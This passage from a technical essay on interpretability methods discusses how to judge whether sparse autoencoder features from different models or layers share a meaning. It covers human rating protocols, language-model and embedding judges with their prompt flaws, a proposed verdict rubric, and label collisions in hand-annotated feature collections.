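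The features came from three conditions, which differed in how well a simple classifier worked when transferred between models. The researchers trained the classifier to recognise a category of image from a few of one model's features, then applied it unchanged to the features with the same numbers in the other model. If the features correspond, the classifier should still recognise the category.

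| Condition | SAE training | Accuracy in the first model | Accuracy after transfer | Correct choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Separate | Above 0.9 | No requirement | 51.7% |
| Poorly aligned | Joint | Above 0.9 | Below 0.2 | 58.6% |
| Well aligned | Joint | Above 0.9 | Above 0.9 | 66.5% |

The eight participants were unpaid colleagues and relatives of the researchers. They knew only what they had read about the study on the welcome screen. After ten practice trials with hand-made features, they played for as long as they liked. Together they completed 2,063 trials, about 688 per condition.

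Dhimoila and colleagues analysed the choices with a model that allows some features to be harder than others and some people to be better at the task. The odds of a correct choice (the number of correct choices for each wrong one) were 1.85 times as high for poorly aligned pairs as for the control (95% credible interval 1.56 to 2.22), and 2.75 times as high for well-aligned pairs as for the control (2.27 to 3.34). They were 1.50 times as high for well-aligned pairs as for poorly aligned pairs (1.24 to 1.81). The odds ratios calculated from the raw percentages are smaller, at 1.32, 1.85 and 1.40, mainly because pooling easy and hard features moves the percentages towards 50%.

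The order of the three conditions is therefore fairly secure, and people see some of what the automatic score measures. In the control, the "correct" answer was in effect another random feature, because nothing in separate training ties feature *k* in one dictionary to feature *k* in another. A result near 50% therefore shows that the test contained no accidental giveaway, but it doesn't show how many features separately trained SAEs share, because nobody had matched the features first.

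The result for well-aligned pairs is surprisingly weak. Suppose that a participant either recognises the match or guesses. If they recognise it with probability *q*, the share of correct choices is

$$p = q + \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 2p - 1$$

With *p* at 66.5%, people recognised only about a third of the well-aligned matches and about a sixth of the poorly aligned ones. This was an easy version of the test, because the wrong option was a random feature, which will usually have nothing to do with the reference. A wrong option that resembled the reference would probably have lowered the scores further.

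Participants may have missed real matches, perhaps because they were moving fast or because the top images shared something less obvious than their overall look. It is also possible that some of the pairs did not match. The classifier can draw on several features at once, so it can carry over even if one of them has no good counterpart. Dhimoila and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not prove that every selected feature is semantically correct. Split-feature trials, in which the match is certain, would have shown how often people miss a real match.

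### More features or more raters

In the same analysis, the odds of a correct choice varied much more between features than between participants, with standard deviations of 1.57 and 0.20 on the log-odds scale. A typical participant chooses correctly roughly 72% of the time for a well-aligned feature of typical difficulty, about 92% for a feature one standard deviation easier, and about 35% for one that much harder. For the feature of typical difficulty, a participant one standard deviation better than typical chooses correctly about 75% of the time, and one that much worse about 68%.

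The 35% is below chance, so for the hardest features people tend to prefer the random set. Asking more people about such a feature would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

This has a direct consequence for planning a study. If *R* raters each judge the same *F* features once, giving *n* trials in all, the uncertainty in the average result (its variance, in log-odds) is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{feature}}^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rater}}^2}{R} + \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

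With 100 features, eight raters and the well-aligned success rate, the variance is about 0.035. Doubling the number of raters reduces it to 0.030, while doubling the number of features reduces it to 0.020. Giving each of the eight raters 100 different features works better still, lowering it to about 0.013 without adding trials. But a study needs some overlap between raters to measure whether they agree. The figure for participants comes from only eight people, who all knew the researchers, so a group of strangers might vary more.

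Forced choices are quick to make, as eight people averaging 23 minutes each spent about 184 minutes on 2,063 trials, or a little over five seconds per trial. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants spent an average of 25 minutes on two neurons of an image SAE. They used five images to work out what each neuron responded to, then predicted its activity on 16 patches in each of ten more images, for a total of 320 predictions at just under five seconds each. People were about as fast per answer in both studies, but the second needed 160 answers for each neuron.

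### A protocol for human raters

Raters should see the activating examples, with the active words marked. If they see written explanations instead, they are partly judging the explainer. Eight to ten passages per feature is a reasonable number, each from a different document so that one repetitive text can't make a broad feature look narrow. The two features' passages should come from separate halves of the corpus. Otherwise two closely correlated features will often have the same passages, and a rater can match the text without considering the meaning.

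The passages should include weak activations as well as strong ones. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one if people look at just the top examples. They divided each feature's activity into 11 equal ranges and sampled from all of them. When people compare two features, sampling this way can reveal that the features match at strong activations but differ at weaker ones. Showing the strength of each activation helps, because weak examples fitted the overall interpretation less well even for good features, so a mismatch found only in the weakest passages should count for less.

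The question given to judges must make clear how specific a match has to be. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two features in one dictionary with a decoder cosine similarity of 0.759. One is active on "they", the other on "he" and "she", and in fresh text they were never active on the same token. Someone asked whether these features are "similar" will say yes, as will someone who thinks "third-person pronouns" is specific enough. Instructions written for model judges can be adapted for people. *TRACE* (2026) specifies that "a shared broad topic or a loose relationship is not sufficient". *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) reserves "same" for descriptions that name one feature, and uses "compatible" when one description is a special case of the other.

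Raters also need to know how their judgements will be used, because that determines how finely they should distinguish meanings. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for other Southern states could reasonably be grouped together, but features for Texas need their own group.

Each question should also ask about only one thing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), people saw two grids of 16 images, each from a different neuron, and chose which one "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". That suited the study's purpose of comparing how coherent the two neurons were. But two grids can each be coherent and have nothing in common, so a study of matching should ask about the relation between the grids. For text, a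 workable version is "Do the marked words in these two sets have the same specific thing in common? A shared broad topic is not enough." The answers could be "same", "one is a narrower case of the other", "related but distinct", "unrelated" and "cannot tell".

Raters should not know which model, layer or method a feature came from, or what similarity score the numerical method gave the pair. Seeing a similarity of 0.95 next to a pair would strongly encourage them to accept it. Feature numbers can also reveal the answer. In the forced-choice study, the correct candidate had the same number as the reference. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), people used an explanation to pick which of two texts activates a feature, without seeing the method names, feature numbers, correct answers or source question numbers.

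Each rater should see the pairs in a different order, and the two features should swap sides at random. Raters get tired and their standards drift as they see more pairs, so a fixed order would affect the same pairs for every rater.

Raters also need to be able to say that they can't tell. Zhang and Wang had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge pairs of features twice from up to eight contexts each, with the order of the two features reversed the second time. For 51.4% of the pairs they had selected as possible subdivisions of one concept, the model found the evidence insufficient in at least one pass. People might do better or worse, but without this option they would have to guess on such pairs, and their guesses would look like real verdicts. Studies should report the share of undecided pairs, because the main result can depend on whether those pairs are counted. Both passes identified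 distinct subclasses of a common parent in 15.8% of all the pairs Zhang and Wang selected, which is about 33% of those the model could assess in both passes.

At least two people should judge part of the sample independently, since their agreement shows whether the criterion is clear enough to apply. Often it isn't clear enough even for specialists. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers labelled relations between interpretations of 40 features as "Equivalent", "Shift" or "Break", without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on 70.0% of the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.576.

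Each rater's original verdict should stay in the data even when raters disagree. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four annotators marked whether texts expressed ambition or envy and flagged borderline cases. The researchers then kept only the texts with near-complete agreement, which left 360 of 397 for ambition and 471 of 500 for envy. This makes sense for producing clean examples of a concept, but when testing a judge, it removes the hardest cases and makes the judge look better than it is. A majority vote among three people has a milder form of the same problem, because it treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous verdict.

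### Yes-or-no, graded and forced-choice questions

The form of the question can decide the answer, as the pronoun features show:

| Form of question | Likely verdict on "they" and "he/she" | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Depends on how strict the rater is | Leads straight to a count or a merge | Confuses a lenient rater with a similar pair |
| Graded, with named categories | "Related but distinct" | Records partial matches | Raters disagree about the boundaries |
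| Forced choice against a random feature | "He/she" is the match for "they" | Has a known chance level, whatever the rater's strictness | Gives a winner even when neither candidate matches |

Yes-or-no questions suit clear-cut pairs, but many pairs above the usual similarity threshold are harder to classify. Zhang and Wang looked at pairs within the same dictionary whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, about 30% of these pairs were active on nearly the same tokens. In 15%, one feature's tokens fell mostly within the other's. Another 22% had almost no tokens in common, and the remaining third overlapped in part. Patterns of activity don't settle whether the meanings match, but these results suggest that a single yes or no would have to cover several different relationships. Named categories are also easier to apply consistently than a scale from 1 to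 10, because one person may give a pair a 6 where another gives it a 4.

A forced choice avoids the problem of strictness, because the rater only has to compare two candidates. But the result depends on which wrong option is offered. The 66.5% in the image study doesn't mean that 66.5% of the pairs shared a meaning, and it can't be compared with a figure from a study that used harder alternatives. *SAEExplainer* used a harder alternative, a text that was similar in meaning to the right one but didn't activate the feature.

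Cao and colleagues combined the approaches when they compared methods for finding matches. They used features that respond to sums such as "3 + 5 =", and recorded each feature's activity on all 100 sums of two single digits. Because this covered the whole domain, they did not have to choose examples. Ten volunteers then considered 100 target features. For each target, they saw one candidate from each method, without being told which method had proposed it. They could mark any number of candidates as "valid", meaning the same as the target, and pick the "best". They could also skip the target if nothing fitted, which mattered because the methods had to find a partner within the same dictionary, and it might not contain a second feature with that role. The volunteers rated the researchers' own method well above the others.

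The graded question is the best default, even for a study that needs a yes or no, because the researcher can convert its categories to yes or no by a rule chosen before anyone sees the verdicts. A study of duplicates would accept only "same", while one that tracks a concept across layers might also accept "one is a narrower case of the other". Forced choice is more useful for comparing two matching methods, when the researcher needs to know which method finds better partners but not how many of those partners are true counterparts.

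## Asking a language model to compare two explanations

A language model can replace the human rater. The cheapest way to use one is to have it compare two short explanations. First, an explainer model reads each feature's activating examples and writes an explanation. The researcher can skip this step if Neuronpedia already has explanations for the features. Next, a judge model grades each pair of explanations, given instructions about what counts as a match. The researcher then averages the grades or counts how many pairs received each one.

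A language model that compares two explanations has no access to the features themselves, so a wrong explanation can easily lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose an explainer describes 80% of features correctly and its mistakes are independent. Both explanations are then correct for only 64% of pairs. For the other 36%, even a perfect judge would be working from at least one wrong explanation.

### SAE Match and the early layers of Gemma 2

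Balagansky and colleagues used a judge of this kind to evaluate SAE Match, the numerical method that paired the Gemma 2 sports features. SAE Match looks for the one-to-one pairing π of two layers' features that gives the smallest total squared distance between their directions:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_i \left\lVert \theta_i\, d_i - \theta'_{\pi(i)}\, d'_{\pi(i)} \right\rVert^2$$

These SAEs set a feature's activity to zero when it falls below that feature's threshold. Hidden states grow larger in later layers, and the thresholds grow with them. Multiplying each feature's direction by its threshold therefore accounts for the difference in scale, a step Balagansky and colleagues call folding. The full method also compares encoder weights, although decoder directions alone worked about as well. The method uses no text, whereas the explanations are based on text that activates the features,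 so the judge's grades are a partly independent check on the pairs.

The judge read the Neuronpedia explanations of two matched features and graded the pair "SAME", "MAYBE" or "DIFFERENT". Each experiment followed 100 features through 16 layers, which gave about 1,600 gradings. With roughly 100 gradings per layer, a share of 50% at any one layer has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Gradings along a path also share explanations, so one bad explanation can make several gradings wrong.

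Balagansky and colleagues first used GPT-4o as the judge, then switched to the faster GPT-4o mini because the results barely differed. That similarity justifies the switch, but it doesn't show that either model judges accurately, since two related models reading the same explanations can make the same mistakes.

Folding improved the grades, and within a given pair of layers, features that were closer together were more likely to be graded "SAME". When features from layers 10, 12 and 20 were compared with their matches in later layers, the similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. In the early layers, the judge graded almost no pairs "SAME", and the number began to rise only after layer 10.

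The researchers mainly attribute this to the SAEs. The average number of features active on a token varies widely between early layers (141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3, 125 at layer 4 and 68 at layer 5). When they substituted SAEs whose averages varied less between layers, the matched features predicted the next layer's hidden states better. They report this improvement only for the hidden states, not for the judge's grades. Their list of SAEs also suggests that there is another cause. The average stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, yet the "SAME" verdicts are still near zero for several layers after layer 5.

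The researchers also suggest that features in the early layers may have several unrelated meanings, which a one-line explanation captures poorly. Their measure of how often matched features were active together supports this. It was also low in the early layers, but not zero, so some of the early matches seem informative even though the judge rejected nearly all of them.

Split-feature pairs, in which both explanations come from the same feature, could show whether a "DIFFERENT" verdict reflects a bad match or bad explanations. If the judge also called early-layer split-feature pairs "DIFFERENT", its verdicts on matched pairs would be weak evidence about the quality of the matching.

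### Flaws in the prompt

Balagansky and colleagues define "SAME" as having identical meanings, but their published prompt omits that definition and sets a looser standard. The language model acting as judge gave a number from 1 to 3, with 3 defined as "comparable, explanation is about the same things". By that standard, two features about sports statistics are comparable even if one is active on players' names and the other on scores.

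The example of a good match has the same problem. It pairs "words related to data labeling and classification" with "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format", and the rationale describes them as directly comparable. But the two features might never be active on the same token, because the first description fits words such as "annotate" and "category", while the second fits product codes and field names.

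Another example contradicts the scale. It compares the data-labelling description with "terms related to observation and measurement in a scientific context". According to its rationale, the topics are different and the two descriptions share only a technical vocabulary. The prompt defines a 1 as a different topic, but the grade in the example is 2. The other two examples don't end with a grade, so this is the judge's only complete demonstration of how to turn a rationale into a number.

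A judge that follows this example will put some unrelated pairs that sound alike in the middle category. That category was already unclear, because the prompt defines a 2 as "semi-comparable or neutral" and adds that the explanations may or may not be about the same thing. It therefore mixes these pairs with pairs that partly match and pairs the judge is unsure about. This makes the share of "SAME" verdicts more reliable than the split between "MAYBE" and "DIFFERENT".

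The prompt also includes instructions to avoid position bias and ignore the length of the explanations. We can't tell from the instructions alone whether the judge has followed them, so it would be safer to present each pair in both orders and see whether the verdict changes.

To show how features change over several layers, Balagansky and colleagues scored "DIFFERENT" as 1, "MAYBE" as 2 and "SAME" as 3, and averaged the scores. This assumes that "MAYBE" is halfway between "DIFFERENT" and "SAME". The grades have an order, but nothing in the prompt puts "MAYBE" at the midpoint, and scoring it differently can change which layer looks better.

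Suppose that at one layer half the pairs are "SAME" and half are "DIFFERENT", while at another 10% are "SAME", 85% "MAYBE" and 5% "DIFFERENT". If the verdicts score 3 for "SAME", 2 for "MAYBE" and 1 for "DIFFERENT", the averages are 2.00 and 2.05, so the second layer looks slightly better. If "MAYBE" scores 1.5 instead, which is reasonable if many of those pairs have different topics, the second average drops to 1.63 and the first layer is clearly ahead. One layer is better however the scores are spaced only if it has more "SAME" verdicts and fewer "DIFFERENT" ones. Readers can check this if all three shares are reported.

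### PW-MCC and a ten-point scale

A study of different training runs used a much finer scale. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how closely two runs agree with a score they call the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of *n* features, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)} \rvert}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert}$$

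Despite its name, this measure is the average cosine similarity between features under the best one-to-one pairing, which the Hungarian algorithm finds. It equals 1 when the two dictionaries differ only in the order, scale and sign of their features.

On one layer of Pythia 160M, with 16,384 features and three runs for each design, TopK SAEs scored highest, at about 0.82, and standard SAEs lowest, at 0.47. A score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of features recur, so it can't be compared directly with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose counted as shared in a larger Pythia dictionary.

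Two SAE training runs can also match the true features more closely than they match each other. When Song and colleagues created artificial data from 80 known features and gave the SAE room for 160, each run recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the runs' similarity to each other was only 0.77. With this extra room, several learned features can represent one true feature, and different runs can learn different versions of it. A judge might rightly say that two of these versions share a meaning even though their cosine similarity is modest.

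To test whether similar directions get similar descriptions, Song and colleagues matched the features of two TopK runs on Pythia. They ran 100,000 texts through the model, picked the ten that activated each feature most strongly, and marked the active tokens. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation of each feature from these texts. The same model then rated the similarity of the two explanations in a pair from 1 to 10. The researchers divided the pairs into five bins by cosine similarity and had 20 pairs rated in each:

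| Cosine similarity | Average explanation similarity | Matched pairs in the bin | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 to 0.113 | 1.71 | 34 | 0.2% |
| 0.113 to 0.195 | 2.19 | 311 | 1.9% |
| 0.195 to 0.336 | 3.27 | 975 | 6.0% |
| 0.336 to 0.580 | 4.12 | 1,423 | 8.7% |
| 0.580 to 1 | 8.28 | 13,640 | 83.3% |

The scores rise at every step, so the directions and the descriptions clearly agree to some extent. It is harder to say how similar the explanations are overall. The plain average of the five scores is 3.91, which suggests that most features get a rather different explanation in the second run. But that average counts the 34 pairs in the lowest bin as heavily as the 13,640 in the highest. Weighting each score by the number of pairs in its bin gives

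$$\frac{34(1.71) + 311(2.19) + 975(3.27) + 1{,}423(4.12) + 13{,}640(8.28)}{16{,}383} \approx 7.49$$

The weighted average is the better estimate of how a typical matched pair would score. It depends heavily on the top bin, which contains 83% of the pairs but supplied only 20 of the 100 ratings. If scores in that bin have a standard deviation of 2, sampling error there alone makes the average uncertain by about 0.7 points in either direction.

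The top bin is also wide, running from 0.58 to 1, because each bin's upper limit is about 1.7 times its lower one. It includes the common matching threshold of 0.7, so the results can't show whether explanations start to diverge just above that threshold, just below it or nowhere near it.

Poor explanations could also account for some of the trend. Song and colleagues found that rarely active features have lower cosine similarities, averaging 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. An explainer may also have weaker evidence for rare features. The explanations of rare features would then differ partly because the features differ and partly because the explanations are poor.

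### How an error in an explanation reaches the verdict

Song and colleagues describe their pipeline but don't print the judge's prompt, so readers can't tell what a score of 4 was supposed to mean. They print five example pairs from each bin, with explanations and scores. In every bin, the examples' average score is 0.9 to 2.1 points above the average for the whole bin, so the examples make weak matches look better than they usually are. They still help show how individual scores came about.

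The five examples from the 0.336–0.580 bin have scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, so the bin's average of 4.12 covers a wide range. In the pair that the judge scored 9, both features respond to the word "yellow". Most readers would accept that pair, but a threshold of 0.7 would have discarded it.

In other examples, the explainer seems to have described the researchers' own markings. The pipeline highlighted active tokens by enclosing them in marks that look like angle brackets, and five of the 50 printed explanations mention angle brackets or a ">" sign. One feature supposedly responds to the token ".>" in numbers and code, and its match responds to the full stop used as a decimal point. If the ">" came only from the highlighting, the two features could be nearly the same, but the judge scored the pair 4.

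The same mistake can also raise a score. In the 0.113–0.195 bin, where the average score is 2.19, one pair scored 6. One of its explanations describes paired symbols that separate sections of code, and the other describes "closing angle brackets that terminate LaTeX-style or math expression delimiters". If both explanations actually describe the highlighting, the high score comes from an error they share. The judge could not detect that error because it was not given the activating examples that would have exposed it.

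A researcher can reduce this risk by checking each explanation's detection score first. A pair should count as undecided if either score is low, as it is for Paulo and Belrose's explanation "Punctuation marks".

### Comparing a proposed explanation with a reference

A judge can also score a new way of writing explanations by comparing each new explanation with an existing one of the same feature. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to describe a feature of Llama 3.1 8B from its direction, without activating examples. For 1,550 features they had not seen in training, GPT-4.1 mini compared the models' descriptions with the Neuronpedia explanations. It used a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to 0 to 100.

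The first question in the prompt is whether the description is accurate about when the feature activates. The judge can't check this because it sees only the two descriptions. It can only assess whether they agree.

It also tells the judge to choose 5 when unsure between 4 and 5. Choosing 5 instead of 4 adds 25 points to a feature's score, so if the judge applied this rule to a fifth of the features, the average would rise by 5 points. The rule applies to every explainer, so it affects comparisons between them less than it affects the scores themselves, but a score of 76 under this rule isn't equivalent to 76 under a stricter one.

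The best way to resolve doubt depends on the purpose. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) also used a five-point scale in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, but they told their judge to do the opposite and choose the lower score when uncertain.

Studies also differ in how they treat descriptions that are broader or narrower than the reference. In Li and colleagues' prompt, "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4 when the reference is "references to music". *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked for a yes or no and counted a description as agreeing if it was broader or narrower than the reference, or named an associated concept, so "music" would pass as a description of a jazz feature. This is a fair way to check that an explanation has the right general subject, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to merge a jazz feature with a music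 feature.

The reference can also be wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest possible score and traced the cause of each low score. Only about 27% were ordinary errors by the explainer. Roughly 44% came from poor reference explanations, 11% from the judge, and 18% involved features so rarely active that they are hard to describe. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The trained model correctly described phrases that express a comparison or contrast, but its description scored zero against the reference, which was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes".

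This check covered only low scores, so it could not reveal undeserved high ones. The models learned from Neuronpedia explanations and may have picked up some of the mistakes common in them. A description that repeats such a mistake would agree with the reference and score well.

Li and colleagues also had another model predict each feature's activity from its explanation, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activity. The reference explanations scored 43.3 out of 100, and those from the version of Llama trained to explain its own features scored 45.1. When the judge compared that model's explanations with the references, they scored 76.2, on a scale where the references would by definition score 100. The judge's scale therefore counts the references as perfect, even though they predict activity no better than the explanations being tested.

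Copying the explanation of the most similar feature in the training set scored 58.5 with the judge. This is a more useful baseline than zero because a method can reach it without describing the new feature.

Meng and colleagues tried to avoid bad references by having a model filter them for coherence, specificity and support from the activating examples. Their best-trained system agreed with 52.3% of references that passed an ordinary filter and 56.1% of those that passed a stricter one. The small difference suggests either that the ordinary filter had already removed most of the bad references or that the stricter one couldn't detect the rest. Meng and colleagues caution that agreement with a reference doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

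### Text embeddings as a cheaper judge

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and the cosine similarity between two vectors roughly measures how alike the texts are. When there are many possible pairs, this takes much less computation than using a language-model judge. Comparing every explanation in one 16,384-feature dictionary with every explanation in another takes 32,768 embeddings and some simple arithmetic, whereas a judge would have to process 268 million pairs.

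Goel and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, though on a different task. They trained language models to drop hints about a secret topic, then tried to identify each topic from the change in the model's weights. A judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated how close each guess was to the true topic. They repeated the scoring with an OpenAI embedding model and rescaled its similarities to the same 1–5 range. The ranking of the methods they tested was much the same either way, but some individual scores were far apart:

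| Guess | True topic | Judge | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Oracle of Delphi | 5 | 2.73 |
| science | Unfalsifiable Claim | 4 | 1.72 |
| Halo | Halo Effect in Marketing | 1 | 3.54 |
| Expanding Brain Cells | Expanding Brain | 2 | 4.48 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that embeddings tend to give high scores to shared wording, while a language-model judge is better at identifying shared concepts. For example, Pythia was the priestess who spoke as the Oracle of Delphi. The judge identified this connection, but the embeddings gave the two phrases, which have no words in common, a low score. The embeddings scored "Halo" and "Halo Effect in Marketing" too high, since the two share a word but concern different subjects. Similarly, "Expanding Brain" is an internet meme and has nothing to do with brain cells.

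The judge isn't always more accurate, however. It gave a 4 to "science" as a guess for "Unfalsifiable Claim", but its instructions reserve that score for closely related variants such as "Movies" and "Cinema", and "science" is much broader. The embedding score of 1.72 seems more accurate. These pairs are among the largest disagreements that Goel and colleagues found, so they show what kinds of error each method makes but not how often.

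Feature explanations pose an additional problem for embeddings, because they often follow a template. "References to legal documents" and "references to cooking methods" share an opening and a style, which raises their similarity. To correct for this, a researcher can subtract the average similarity between an explanation and the explanations of unrelated features. If *s* is the similarity, *a* an explanation from one dictionary and *b* one from the other, the corrected score for pair *i* is

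$$\text{lift}_i = s(a_i, b_i) - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} s(a_i, b_j)$$

Suppose one pair has a similarity of 0.62, but its first explanation has an average similarity of 0.55 to unrelated explanations. The lift, or difference, is only 0.07, so most of the apparent match comes from style or vagueness. A pair with a similarity of 0.48 and an average of 0.20 has a lift of 0.28 and is probably the better match, despite its lower raw score.

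The correction depends on which explanations serve as the unrelated ones. If they cover subjects like war, cooking and medicine, a pair about hockey statistics and football statistics will have a high lift, because the two are much closer to each other than to anything else in the set. With such a set, a high lift shows that two explanations share a subject, but not that they describe the same feature. Testing whether they do requires hard negatives, which are explanations of different features on the same subject. The set should also exclude explanations that happen to be identical to the right one, which are common enough to need separate treatment.

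The same idea works for a judge's grades. If shuffled pairs average 2.5 out of 10, a matched pair that gets a 3 is barely above the average for unrelated explanations.

### A better rubric

Many of these faults are easy to fix in the wording of the prompt. The following version is for explanations of what activates a feature:

> Below are descriptions of what activates two features of a neural network. Assume both are accurate. Do they describe the same specific pattern? Judge the meaning, and ignore differences in wording or length. A shared word, broad subject or writing style is not enough. Give your reason in one sentence, then choose one verdict from the list. If a description is too vague to compare, choose "cannot tell".

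The list of verdicts should come with examples, each with a reason that agrees with its verdict:

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Both describe one specific pattern, perhaps in different words | The word "yellow" applied to objects; "yellow" in phrases about colour |
| First is narrower, or second is narrower | One pattern is a special case of the other | Jazz musicians and concerts; music |
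| Related but distinct | The patterns are of the same kind, but neither includes the other | "To be" as an auxiliary verb; "have" as an auxiliary verb |
| Unrelated | They share at most a word, a broad field or a technical tone | The video game *Halo*; the halo effect in marketing |
| Cannot tell | A description is vague, or the two describe different things about the features | Diseases such as cancer; scientific terms for important issues |

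Telling the judge to assume that the descriptions are accurate limits it to a question it can answer. The researcher checks their accuracy separately, with detection scores or by reading activating examples. The "cannot tell" verdict replaces a rule that moves doubtful cases to a higher or lower rating, so "related but distinct" is reserved for pairs that fall in between. "Cannot tell" also applies when one explanation describes what activates its feature and the other describes the words its feature promotes.

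Researchers are less likely to average named verdicts than numerical scores, but they can still reduce them to a single figure, such as the share of pairs judged "same". Like human raters, the language model should see each pair in both orders, mixed with shuffled and split-feature pairs, and should not see the pair's cosine similarity.

When comparing a proposed explanation with a reference, researchers need to count the two "narrower" verdicts separately. A proposal that is broader than the reference may be too vague to be useful, and one that is narrower may leave out some of what activates the feature. The proposal may also be right and the reference too narrow or too broad, which the researcher can find out only by going back to the activating examples.

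## When one explanation fits several features

Even a perfect judge of explanations can wrongly match two features, because an accurate explanation may be true of many features. For example, one feature may respond to plural nouns in scientific writing and another to plural nouns after a preposition. If both are labeled "plural nouns", a judge who reads only the labels will call them the same. McCann calls this descriptive collision. The opposite error also occurs, when two good descriptions of one feature seem to describe different features.

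### 722 features with 235 labels

McCann looked for collisions in a public collection of features that researchers had labelled by hand. The collection contains 470 features from Gemma 2 2B and 277 from Pythia 70M. McCann removed one duplicate, which should leave 746 features, but reports results for 722.

The 722 features have only 235 distinct labels. Of these, 129 each apply to just one feature, and the other 106 cover the remaining 593 features, or 82.1% of the collection. The table shows some of the most common labels. A site is one component of one layer, such as its attention output.

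| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |

McCann's text describes the 18 sites for "plural nouns" as 18 layers, but the caption to the list of common labels shows that each site is a combination of a layer and a component.

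McCann also reports that the average label covers 3.07 features, which is 722 divided by 235. This understates how often a researcher will run into a large group, because it counts a label with one feature as heavily as a label with 101. Someone who picks a feature at random is 101 times as likely to land on "plural nouns" as on a label that appears once. If *n* is the number of features with a given label, the average size of the group that a randomly chosen feature belongs to is

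$$\frac{1}{722}\sum_{\text{labels}} n^2$$

The 15 largest groups alone contribute 14,588 to the sum, so the average is at least 20.

A judge who compares labels will therefore accept many pairs without real evidence that the features share a meaning. The 101 features labeled "plural nouns" form 5,050 pairs, and the two labels are identical in every pair, so a better judge model or prompt would not help.

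### How much a label narrows the choice

To measure the problem across a whole collection, McCann defines descriptive resolution, the amount of information that a label gives about which feature it belongs to. For *N* features, it is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_{\text{labels}} \frac{n}{N}\log_2 n$$

The first term is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one feature, and the second is the average number still needed after reading the label. Suppose a collection has eight features. Four have the label "plural nouns", two have "she", and the other two have labels of their own. Singling out one of eight features takes log₂ 8 = 3 questions. After reading "plural nouns", there are four candidates left, which takes two more questions. After reading "she", it takes one more, and after either of the other labels, none. The average number of remaining questions is

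$$\frac{4}{8}(2) + \frac{2}{8}(1) + \frac{2}{8}(0) = 1.25$$

The resolution is therefore 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 bits, or 58% of the maximum.

For McCann's collection, the labels supply 6.65 of a maximum 9.50 bits, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

Resolution can be high even when labels are ambiguous. If each label covered two of the 722 features, no label would identify a single feature, but the resolution would still be 89%. Those labels could still be correct if the collection combined two training runs and each label covered a feature from one run and its true counterpart in the other, since counterparts should share a label. Resolution can't distinguish these cases because it counts every shared label as a loss of information. A researcher matching features between dictionaries should therefore calculate resolution separately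 for each dictionary.

### Why this collection has so many collisions

The collection comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced the features behind a few specific behaviours. Much of their work concerned grammatical agreement in four sentence structures. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model has to prefer "have" to "has". They also studied a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their biographies, and found that many of its features simply detected gendered names and pronouns.

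Features that affect the choice between "have" and "has" often relate to plurals. Of the 15 most common labels in the collection, 13 concern singular or plural forms, and those 13 labels cover 307 features, or 43% of the total. The other two are "she" and "he". The same number of randomly chosen features would almost certainly contain fewer collisions, so 82.1% is not an estimate for a typical dictionary.

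Two other aspects of the analysis lower the number of collisions. McCann counts only labels with identical wording, so "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels. Most readers would treat them as one, and the combined group of 41 features would be the second largest in the collection. The collection is also a small sample. Each Pythia dictionary has 32,768 features, so a label that appears once among the 722 might fit many features that nobody annotated.

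It is also unclear how many of these collisions are mistakes. A model can detect that a noun is plural in one layer and carry that information through several later ones, where each layer's SAE will learn its own feature for it. McCann is right that these features are different learned units, but wrong to conclude from this that "plural nouns" can't stand for a single thing the model does. More than half of the repeated labels (60 of 106) span at least two layers, and a researcher tracking a concept through the model would want those features to share a label. McCann acknowledges that some of the repetition may be of this kind.

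A short shared label is also enough for summarising a circuit, where Marks and colleagues group similar features into a single node, but it would be a poor reason to delete 100 of the 101 "plural nouns" features as duplicates. Shared labels are most suspicious within one site, as with the ten "she" features, because a difference in layer can't explain them. Either the dictionary contains near-copies, or the labels leave out how the features differ.

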